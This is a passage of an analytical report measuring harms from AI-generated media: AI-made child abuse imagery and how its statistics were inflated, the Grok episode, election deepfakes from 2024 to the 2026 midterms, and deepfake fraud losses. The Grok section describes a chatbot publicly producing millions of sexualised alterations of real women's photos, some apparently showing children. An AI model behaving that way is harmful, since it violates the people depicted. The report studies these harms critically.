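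A harder problem is that analysts have to recognise an image as AI-made before they can count it. According to Newswav's *‘Infinite violations’*, they label an image as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI, or if its maker left information about how they used AI. The mistakes disappear as the software improves. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. They must therefore be filing some AI images as photographs, and they are likely to misfile more each year, so the IWF's series could understate growth even if analysts searched in the same places every year.

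AI images remain a small part of what the hotline handles, at 1% of the 449,298 images that analysts recorded as CSAM in 2025. The true share could be several times higher and still be small. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most serious of the three categories in British law. They placed 23% of the AI still images in that category, compared with 15% of still images made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images.

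The IWF doesn't know how many children these images depict. Some people generate large sets of images of the same child. Others use pictures of children whose abuse is already on record, which victimises those children again each time without adding to the number of victims.

Reports to a helpline that the IWF runs with Childline, a British counselling service, come closer to a count of victims. Under-18s can use the helpline to ask for help in removing sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to indicate that an image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 such reports for 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the images met the legal definition of CSAM in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports. The figures rely on the child's belief that the image is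 fake, and they include images faked with ordinary editing software. They cover only children who know about the image, know about the helpline and are willing to use it, so they are a minimum and probably far below the true number.

### How one company's reports changed the American figures

The most widely quoted numbers come from the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has run since 1998. American law requires online companies to report CSAM to the tipline when they become aware of it on their services, and members of the public can report it too. These numbers are counts of reports. A report may contain one file, thousands of files or none, and several reports can concern the same picture.

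In January 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Taken at face value, the last two figures would mean that AI-made CSAM increased more than twentyfold in a year.

Many people took such figures at face value. In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet", that companies had sent the tipline 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gave a slightly lower figure for the same six months, 440,419, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. Supporters of a Senate bill then cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

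In January 2026 two Bloomberg reporters found that Amazon had been checking its AI training data for known CSAM and reporting the matches with the box marked "Generative AI" ticked. Amazon identified the matches by comparing the files' hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints, against a database of known CSAM. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of the files was AI-generated. They were photographs and videos of real children that had ended up in the training data.

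Amazon's reports included many false positives because the company had deliberately set a broad threshold for a match, a spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The spokesperson also said that 99.97% of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies fill in the reporting form, that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so police could do nothing with them.

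The form caused part of the problem. It had a single box for generative AI, which companies ticked when a user had generated CSAM, typed a request for it, or uploaded a known image to a chatbot, and also when the company had found old CSAM in its training data. NCMEC had known about the ambiguity since at least February 2025, when Pfefferkorn and a colleague interviewed its staff.

In all of 2025, Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-linked reports. It had sent 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. Its scanning therefore accounts for about three quarters of the rise in AI-linked reports.

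That leaves about 400,000 reports from everyone else. Childlight, a child safety research institute, appears to use this figure, NCMEC's total without Amazon, when it says that AI-linked reports rose by more than 8,400%, from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025 (EconoTimes, *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*, 2026). This figure is the better one to use, but most of these reports don't involve newly made images either. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) breaks them down.

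| What the 2025 report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM that Amazon's AI division detected in training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies identified in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating a CSAM file with an AI tool, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
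| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through a chatbot | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | more than 133,000 |

The smaller categories add up to about 330,000 reports, not 400,000. The missing reports may be ones that NCMEC could not classify. According to EconoTimes, NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports. Using that figure instead of 133,000 brings the total to almost exactly 400,000.

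NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of the categories into a headline figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. About 145,000 of those concern people who put an existing abuse file through an AI tool. This can produce new abuse images of the child in the file, but NCMEC's description of the category also covers people who "engage" with a file. Only about 7,000 reports clearly concern someone who made or possessed AI CSAM.

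Reports from companies other than Amazon rose sixfold if none of Amazon's 2024 reports carried the AI label, and elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000, if all of them did. Nobody can say how much of this rise came from more abuse and how much from companies starting to look for it or to label it as AI-related in their reports.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made CSAM and that reports of it were "very low-volume". The head of NCMEC's tipline had told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes". Both statements came before NCMEC published its breakdown, and 400,000 reports is not a small number. But as far as the tipline can show, Pfefferkorn was right about the imagery itself, because few of those reports establish that anyone made a new image.

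NCMEC has two other measures that avoid the checkbox problem. One is the number of files its own staff labelled as AI-generated, which came to more than 158,000 images and videos between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that sent the files had flagged only about 11,000. Although the companies overstated the role of AI when they counted reports, they missed most of the AI-made files they submitted.

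NCMEC also counts identified victims. Across 2024 and 2025 it learned of more than 275 children whom offenders had directly victimised with AI-made CSAM, many by someone in their lives. This is the most reliable of NCMEC's numbers because each child counted is known. It is also far too low as a count of all victims, because most reports never lead to an identified victim.

### Asking people directly

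Surveys can reach victims who never contacted a hotline. In the largest survey of adults, which covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made faked intimate images of them. If the respondents resemble a random sample, the random error for a survey this large is only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

Wrong answers are a bigger worry. When few people have had an experience, a small number of careless replies can make up a large part of the result. If one in a hundred unaffected respondents ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, they would account for almost half of the 2.2%. Surveys also miss some victims, and we don't know which error is larger. Even a true figure of 1% would mean millions of adults across ten countries.

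The figures are higher for young people. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that about 6% said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate extrapolates from survey answers to whole populations, which also scales up any error in the answers.

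Thorn's percentage corresponds to roughly 70 of the 1,200 young Americans it surveyed. NCMEC identified 275 child victims, about four times as many, in two years of work on reports from around the world. The groups differ, since the survey includes adults up to the age of 20 and relies on self-reports, but it found so many victims in such a small sample that most of this abuse must never reach a tipline.

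The events in South Korea in 2024 fit this explanation. That August, students and journalists exposed chat channels, many of them organised by school, in which members shared faked sexual images of schoolgirls, students and teachers. The police arrested about 680 people for deepfake sex crimes that year, and about four in five were teenagers. Arrests are yet another unit of measurement, and their number depends on how hard the police look, which was much harder after the scandal broke, but the suspects' ages are still informative. Five years earlier, Ajder and colleagues had found that South Korean pop singers were among the most frequent targets on public websites. A search of those websites would not have found pictures of pupils shared in private chat groups, and the pupils had no public profile by which to recognise them.

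NCMEC is also tracking U.S. cases in which classmates or other peers used apps to make fake nude images of a child and spread them. It has not published a total.

### Grok

Outsiders usually cannot see how many images an AI tool has made. In early 2026, however, users of the social network X prompted its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women so the women appeared undressed or in pornographic situations. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X, so researchers could sample them.

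Mahr writes that "hundreds" of these images appeared on the platform, citing a news report from the first days. Later estimates were thousands of times higher. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December 2025. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times, using its own sample, estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

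The figures don't contradict each other, because the early reporters counted what they had come across, while the later researchers estimated a total from a sample. A random sample of 20,000 is large enough that chance hardly affects the estimate, but the definition of "sexualised" affects it far more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. It did not look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell an altered photograph of a real woman from a picture of someone who doesn't exist. Only the altered photograph is a deepfake, or NCII. The number of real people harmed is unknown, and sampling images can't determine it.

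Even so, if only one in ten of the 3 million pictures showed a real person, that would be 300,000 in 11 days, around 20 times the total number of deepfake videos that Ajder and colleagues found online in 2019. The comparison gives an idea of how much a census of pornography sites would now miss, but it doesn't measure growth, because still images are much easier to make than the face-swapped videos of 2019.

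Governments reacted within weeks. French prosecutors opened an inquiry, Ofcom treated Grok as a system with safety duties under British law, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and Japan also put pressure on X, according to Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*. X blocked certain prompts in some countries. An image made where the prompts still worked could reach those countries within minutes, so the restriction did not necessarily protect people there.

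In the American figures, NCMEC lists X.AI, the company behind Grok, among 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports in 2025 and omitted the information needed to locate the offence from more than half of them. NCMEC says X.AI's and Amazon's reports improved in early 2026. Better reporting will make the 2026 totals more useful to the police but harder to compare with those of 2025.

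## What have deepfakes done to elections?

Most forecasters had worried chiefly about elections, and 2024 was the obvious test because countries with more than half of the world's people held major votes that year. Researchers found few deceptive AI fakes and could not show that any had changed a national result. By the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns were routinely paying for AI fakes, but still nobody could show that one had decided a race.

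### The elections of 2024

The most detailed review is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It covers all 78 cases in a database, compiled by the technology magazine WIRED, of known uses of AI to make political content in that year's elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether each maker meant to deceive and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

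In 39 cases they found no intent to deceive. Nineteen of these were attempts to improve campaign material. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to read out typed messages when he met voters. In Venezuela, journalists had AI avatars present the news so that the government could not retaliate against reporters.

Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive voters in a year of elections. A photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have made something similar to each for a few hundred dollars at most. One supposed AI video actually featured a hired stage actor.

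The cost estimates are relevant to uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what a misuser could already do. They don't measure harm, because a cheap lie can do as much damage as an expensive one. The database also includes only uses that somebody noticed and reported, so it omits any fake that fooled everyone or stayed inside private chat groups. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that many entries may be missing, but they point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, had only 133 entries, even though it went back to September 2023.

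Fact-checkers have also recorded far more cheap fakes than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit that teaches people to judge news, documented more than 1,000 false claims about the 2024 American election and found that about 6% involved AI, while roughly 40% involved cheap fakes. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, one Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited clips as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. Fact-checkers may find mislabelled footage easier to expose because they can trace it to an original, which a generated clip lacks, but that bias would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of 20 to 1.

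Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, found 16 viral fakes in the British general election of 2024, and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. After the American election, they found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result, but said there was too little data on how it affects voters to be sure.

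Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that forecasters overrated the technology because they overrated persuasion in general. Party loyalty, values and social ties shape most votes, so even a large increase in the supply of false material persuades few people. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that people look for stories that fit what they already believe, and that a crude clip satisfies them as well as a polished one. They think this applies best to close, polarised races in which each side can already reach its voters. It may apply less well where one party has far more money and reach than its rivals.

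### Slovakia and New Hampshire

People who argue that a deepfake has already swung an election most often cite a recording from Slovakia. It appeared on Facebook two days before the parliamentary vote of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to a journalist about buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Slovak law requires the media to stay silent about the campaign for the last 48 hours, so the two had little chance to reply. Chesney and Citron had described almost exactly this kind of attack, in which a fake is released on the eve of a vote.

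Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by about 18% to 23%. To have reversed their order, the recording would have had to drive away more than a fifth of Progressive Slovakia's would-be voters, or about half as many if they all switched to Smer. That would be a very large effect for one audio clip in two days. The polls had been close, so the result alone doesn't show whether the recording had an effect. *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), by Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, puts more weight on Slovaks' existing distrust of institutions and on politicians who spread falsehoods themselves. Still, Fico's coalition won only 79 of 150 seats, so even a much smaller effect could have mattered.

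In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Investigators estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Biden wasn't on the ballot, but he won as a write-in candidate by more than 50,000 votes, so he would have won even if everyone who received the call had stayed home because of it.

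The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that he didn't need AI, because the call played a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made. They also doubt that many people believed the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote.

Both cases involved audio, as do the closest counterexamples Raza concedes. Audio gives listeners less to check than video does, and voters expect secret recordings to sound bad.

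### How campaigns use the tools

Political operators had their own reasons for making few deceptive fakes. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with 35 people in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its general election that spring. The Taiwanese interviewees were fact-checkers, officials and others who fight propaganda. The Indian interviewees also included influencers, consultants and founders of AI companies who make political content.

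The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promoted or attacked the politician.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the politician | Prime minister Narendra Modi as a dancing rapper | A candidate's speech dubbed into other languages, with the candidate's permission |
| Attacks the politician | Two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | A speech altered to add controversial statements |

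Fact-checkers had prepared mainly for hidden attacks but saw few. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian consultant, deliberately made his picture of a candidate look like a cartoon. He said viewers who liked the message "do not care whether the image is real", so deceiving them would have added legal risk without making the picture more persuasive.

The deepfake makers with reputations to protect said they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, stopped making deepfakes for a time after one of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal and Modi condemned the technology. He later added a visible watermark to his work. The scandal had nothing to do with an election, but it helped make political deepfakes rarer. Balram Vishwakarma, who built a marketing business on a popular Instagram page, said he would get no more work if people in his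 small industry caught him doing something shady.

Interviewees have good reason to describe themselves as scrupulous, and the researchers spoke to no makers in Taiwan. Neither fear restrains an anonymous account or a foreign government. Still, cost alone does not explain why skilled people with the software and paying clients chose to make obvious fakes, and this explanation does.

AI helped propagandists more by increasing their output than by forging scenes. Operators used chatbots to write many versions of one message, so a paid campaign looked like the independent opinions of many people and was harder for fact-checkers to spot. Other groups used AI to translate or to turn text into video. Iranian operatives later went further, using ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world, according to an October 2026 OpenAI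 report described in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Some outlets published the stories. The operation didn't show any real person in a false scene, so a count of deepfakes would miss it.

### From the elections of 2025 to the midterms of 2026

In 2025 candidates began to use deepfakes of their opponents openly. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes several American cases. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York, posted and soon deleted a deepfake advert that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes. In Virginia, a candidate for lieutenant governor staged a debate with an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi after she declined to debate him. Mamdani and Hashmi both won. Utah's lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI image of false results posted before the polls closed.

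Ireland had a case much like Slovakia's. Days before the October 2025 presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote, but she was the clear favourite, so her victory is weak evidence about what such a fake could do in a close contest.

The American midterms brought a much larger increase. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American campaign advertising, counts adverts made or enhanced with AI. Its staff look for AI disclosures in adverts, follow news reports, and watch for AI visuals themselves. The first three rows below are its counts, and the third was reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The last row is a post-election total from the fact-checkers at Poynter, cited in *Political campaigns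 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | AI adverts identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| 4 September | at least 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million |
| After the election | not given | $187 million |

The comparable figure for 2024 was about $50,000, according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. Spending therefore rose more than 3,000-fold, but because the 2024 base was so small, AI's share of all advertising is more informative. By 29 October, campaigns and their allies had spent more than $7 billion on adverts, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Identified AI adverts made up less than 3% of that, and the true share is higher because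 the trackers can't recognise every advert made with AI.

These counts also include AI adverts that aren't deepfakes. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) mentions a Republican advert that attacked Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates in the style of a video game. Nobody has published how many of the adverts showed a real politician saying or doing something they never said or did.

In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a realistic deepfake in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appeared to describe "radicalised white men" as the country's greatest terrorist threat and to praise his own words. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that Talarico never filmed it. PolitiFact reported that, over several days, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI adverts mocking him.

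This seems to contradict the idea that reputation deters known political actors, since the Senate committee is easily identified and still made a realistic attack. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found in September that 69% of AI adverts carried no disclaimer. The law may explain the difference, since American political speech has strong legal protection and no federal rule requires a disclaimer, whereas Indian creators feared defamation charges. Professional norms may also contribute. In FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20% of Republican consultants considered it ethical to make a whole advert with AI without disclosing it, compared with 11% of Democratic ones.

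Republican campaigns and groups paid for 90% of the AI adverts, and the party lost heavily. NPR's headline was *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Talarico won the Senate race in Texas, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1988.

However, the outcome doesn't show how the adverts affected the vote. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and an advert can win some votes for a candidate who still loses. Measuring the effect would take an experiment in which similar voters saw different adverts, or at least a comparison of similar districts with and without them. The result does show that a well-funded stream of deepfakes against one Senate candidate was not enough to beat him.

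Deceptive deepfakes of candidates are no longer rare in the United States, though a sceptic could fairly have called them rare after 2024. The people who predicted in 2018 that politicians' faces would appear in forged videos were right, but early. Many of them expected the makers to be foreign spies or anonymous forgers, whereas the most prominent makers in 2026 were party committees and campaign groups buying advertising under their own names. They also predicted that a deepfake would change the outcome of an election, but no case of this has yet been documented.

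### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Some experts accept that little happened in 2024 and credit the warnings for it. Platforms and governments did act. PolitiFact reported in its review of the year that Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political adverts and that TikTok automatically labelled some AI content. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Some of those refusals must have prevented fakes, although many of the users probably wanted a joke picture, and a determined forger could have switched to an open-weight model, which OpenAI could not control.

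Laws also seem to have helped. Taiwan had made distributing deepfakes of candidates punishable by prison, and the Indian creators said fear of prosecution was one reason they were cautious. Indian fact-checkers saw use of one voice-cloning service fall after it began charging a dollar a month, apparently because payment tied each user to an identity.

The fakes might not have changed a result even without these defences. The 2026 midterms were a rough test, because several defences had weakened by then. Officials quoted in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that federal cooperation with states and technology companies had declined. Platforms had dropped professional fact-checkers. Texas prohibits political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so its law didn't cover the Talarico videos of the spring. Ahmed's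 colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had tested popular chatbots. Ahmed found that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but that safeguards against fake election images still had serious flaws in October.

More fakes appeared as the defences weakened, as people who credit the warnings with limiting the harm would expect, but no documented reversal of an election result followed. This is an imperfect test, because eight years of warnings had made voters and journalists suspicious, and they stayed suspicious after platforms dismissed their fact-checkers. In Bangladesh, which drew far less attention from technology companies than the United States did, propagandists still used more than 20 cheap fakes for every deepfake.

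The warnings probably reduced the number of deepfakes in 2024 and helped people expose them sooner, but there is little reason to think deepfakes would have changed the result of an election without them.

### Is the damage slower and harder to see?

Another reply is that the forecasters were right about harm but people look for the wrong kind. On this view, deepfakes gradually make voters doubt all recordings, which lets politicians dismiss genuine ones as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Donald Trump tried something similar in August 2024, when he falsely said that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made.

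In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, and then some saw the politician make the false claim while others saw a different response or none. When the report was written, the false claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. When the report was on video, the claim largely failed to raise support. The false claims didn't lower participants' general trust in the media.

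These results only partly support the forecasts. The liar's dividend exists, but it was weakest for video, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had predicted would lose its value as proof. However, the experiments predate the spread of convincing video generators, and people who now see AI clips every day may be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real video fake. Repeating the experiments would show whether they are.

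In an earlier British experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. More viewers were left unsure whether it was real than were deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation later put AI disclaimers on a variety of real and fake videos, and voters became markedly more distrustful of a video that carried one, according to FiftyPlusOne. Labeling a genuine recording as AI, by mistake or on purpose, could therefore discredit it.

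Voters also cannot rely on chatbots to settle whether a disputed clip is real. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

Campaigns are already adapting to the doubt. Shuham reports that Talarico turned the attacks on him into adverts of his own, one with the notice "Made by humans, not AI". He was right that the attacks were AI-made, but once voters have learned that many attacks are, a candidate with something to hide can falsely make the same complaint. Nobody has counted how often that happens. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises survey results in which election officials named the loss of public trust in elections as one of their main concerns about AI content. These results don't show whether trust has fallen.

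The most plausible of the replies is that deepfakes slowly damage trust. It is also the hardest to refute, because its defenders rarely say how much distrust they expect or by when. Experiments so far have found the effect, but its size outside them is unknown.

### Was the technology too crude?

In 2018 Hwang thought deepfakes were too costly to be worth a propagandist's trouble. If so, one could argue that the danger is only delayed and that better software will bring it. The rise in spending between 2024 and 2026 fits that argument well, at least for use. Republican operatives told Axios that AI adverts were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, and they bought many more.

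The quality of deepfakes is a weaker explanation for their effect on votes. The software has improved, yet no one has found a larger effect in 2026 than in 2024. *Generative Propaganda* casts doubt on whether quality or distribution ever held back skilled operators. Technologists in the study got around restrictions by running models on their own computers, and campaigns got around the limits of social media by hiring influencers and messaging voters directly. A fake needed a story that people already half believed, at a moment when nobody could check it. Taiwanese fact-checkers dismissed a fake video of an American congressman endorsing a Taiwanese party simply because the real event would have made headlines around the world.

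The effect of a secret forgery on a close election remains nearly untested. Most of the 2026 adverts came from known sponsors, and viewers knew they were watching an attack. Some operatives told Axios that most voters could now spot an AI clip and might punish the campaign behind it. With a secret forgery, voters would not know whom to punish. If it looked or sounded like a leak and appeared a day before a close vote, party loyalty would protect the victim less, because a few thousand undecided people could decide the result. Slovakia in 2023 is still the only prominent national case of that kind in a close race, and researchers cannot know how people would have voted without the recording.

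## What has deepfake fraud cost?

The forecasts of deepfake fraud largely came true. Reports of thieves using cloned voices began in 2019, about a year after *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted this kind of theft, and in 2024 a gang stole $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup with a faked video meeting. The total cost of deepfake fraud is far less certain. The first official American breakdown links AI to 4.3% of the money people reported losing to internet crime in 2025. That figure includes AI frauds that didn't use deepfakes and leaves out deepfakes that victims never recognised.

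### Three thefts

In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy firm sent €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier after a caller he believed to be the head of the firm's German parent company told him to pay within an hour. He recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The thieves called twice more, but he refused to pay again because a promised reimbursement had not arrived by the third call, which came from an Austrian number.

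This account comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which paid the claim and did not name the firm. The insurer's fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, believed the thieves had used commercial voice software. He had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. His test shows that a voice clone was possible, but a good mimic might also have fooled the executive. The police investigation ended without identifying a suspect.

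In the next known case, in January 2020, a branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like a director of the company and said it was about to buy another business. After receiving emails that included a letter authorising a lawyer to handle the purchase, the manager transferred $35 million. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the American court filing in which the United Arab Emirates asked for help tracing the money. Emirati investigators concluded that the thieves had used "deep voice" technology.

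Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) repeat a different version in *Warning*, placing the manager in Hong Kong and writing that he sent only $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. The smaller sum is probably a misreading, because investigators traced two transfers totalling about $416,000 to accounts in the United States, and the rest of the money went elsewhere.

In January 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received an email about a confidential transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first but, after a video meeting with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues, sent the thieves HK$200 million in 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) reported these details when Arup confirmed that it was the victim.

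Police believe the thieves made the meeting in advance from public video and audio of the executive, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The employee therefore never had a conversation with a deepfake. The thieves ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. This required less advanced technology than the chatbot Brundage and colleagues had imagined, which could hold a video conversation while posing as somebody else.

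All three thefts were new versions of an old fraud, in which criminals pose as an executive and demand an urgent or secret payment. American victims reported losing about $2.7 billion to business email fraud in 2022. The gang that stole from Arup might have got some of the money with emails alone, so the full sum does not measure the uplift from deepfakes. But the employee had doubts, and seeing familiar faces seems to have settled them.

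### Hong Kong's police records

Hong Kong's police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. In the first, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to obtain HK$200,000 in loans. The second was the Arup case. In the third, an employee of a trading company transferred nearly HK$4 million after a half-hour video meeting with a fake boss.

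The legislator who had asked for these figures cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in a year. Police had received one case in the quarter that the study covered. Both numbers may be accurate if the study counted failed attempts, such as fake faces that a bank's identity check rejected, since companies rarely report those to the police. But the tenfold rise is from an unstated base, and the police figures show that there were few successful, recognised thefts.

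A few thefts can still noticeably raise a city's total fraud losses. Online fraud losses in Hong Kong rose 37% in the first five months of 2024, to HK$2.2 billion, although the number of reports rose by less than 1%. Lo (2024) quotes a police insider who attributed part of the increase to two deepfake cases, the Arup theft and the fake boss's meeting. Together they cost about HK$204 million, roughly a third of the increase.

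Deepfake losses have been just as uneven since then. Hong Kong's largest fraud of any kind in the first nine months of 2025 was a deepfake case, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. The thieves impersonated an acquaintance of the victim and diverted transfers of virtual assets worth HK$145 million, about 2.6% of all fraud losses in those months. From January to May 2026, the police recorded no deepfake scams among 11,565 technology crimes that cost HK$2.07 billion, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026).

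Criminals in Hong Kong may have used deepfakes even though the police recorded no cases, since the police can record only what a victim or an investigator notices. But if cloned voices and faces had become the normal way to steal money there, total losses would probably have grown. They fell by 11% in 2025, to about HK$8.1 billion, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*.

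### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints linked to AI separately. There were 22,364 of them, or 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints. Their losses came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Losses in AI-linked complaints | All reported losses | AI-linked share |
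|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Impersonating the government | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
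| All internet crime | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-linked losses. The FBI says investment scammers use chatbots to carry on thousands of different conversations with possible victims, and they make fake videos or voices of celebrities, executives and other trusted people recommending a scheme. Only the fake videos and voices are deepfakes, and the FBI does not say how much of the $632 million involved them.

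The FBI's definition could also make the figure too high. A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint about a fake fund that claimed to trade using AI would count, even if people wrote every message. So would one from a victim who only suspected that a chatbot had written an email. The total includes $10 million from complaints about copyright and counterfeit goods, which have little to do with impersonation. Each complaint also adds its entire loss, including whatever the criminals would have stolen without AI.

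People who think the figure is too low usually argue that victims often cannot tell when a criminal has used AI. The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in the remaining losses, so experiments on whether people can recognise synthetic media are better evidence.

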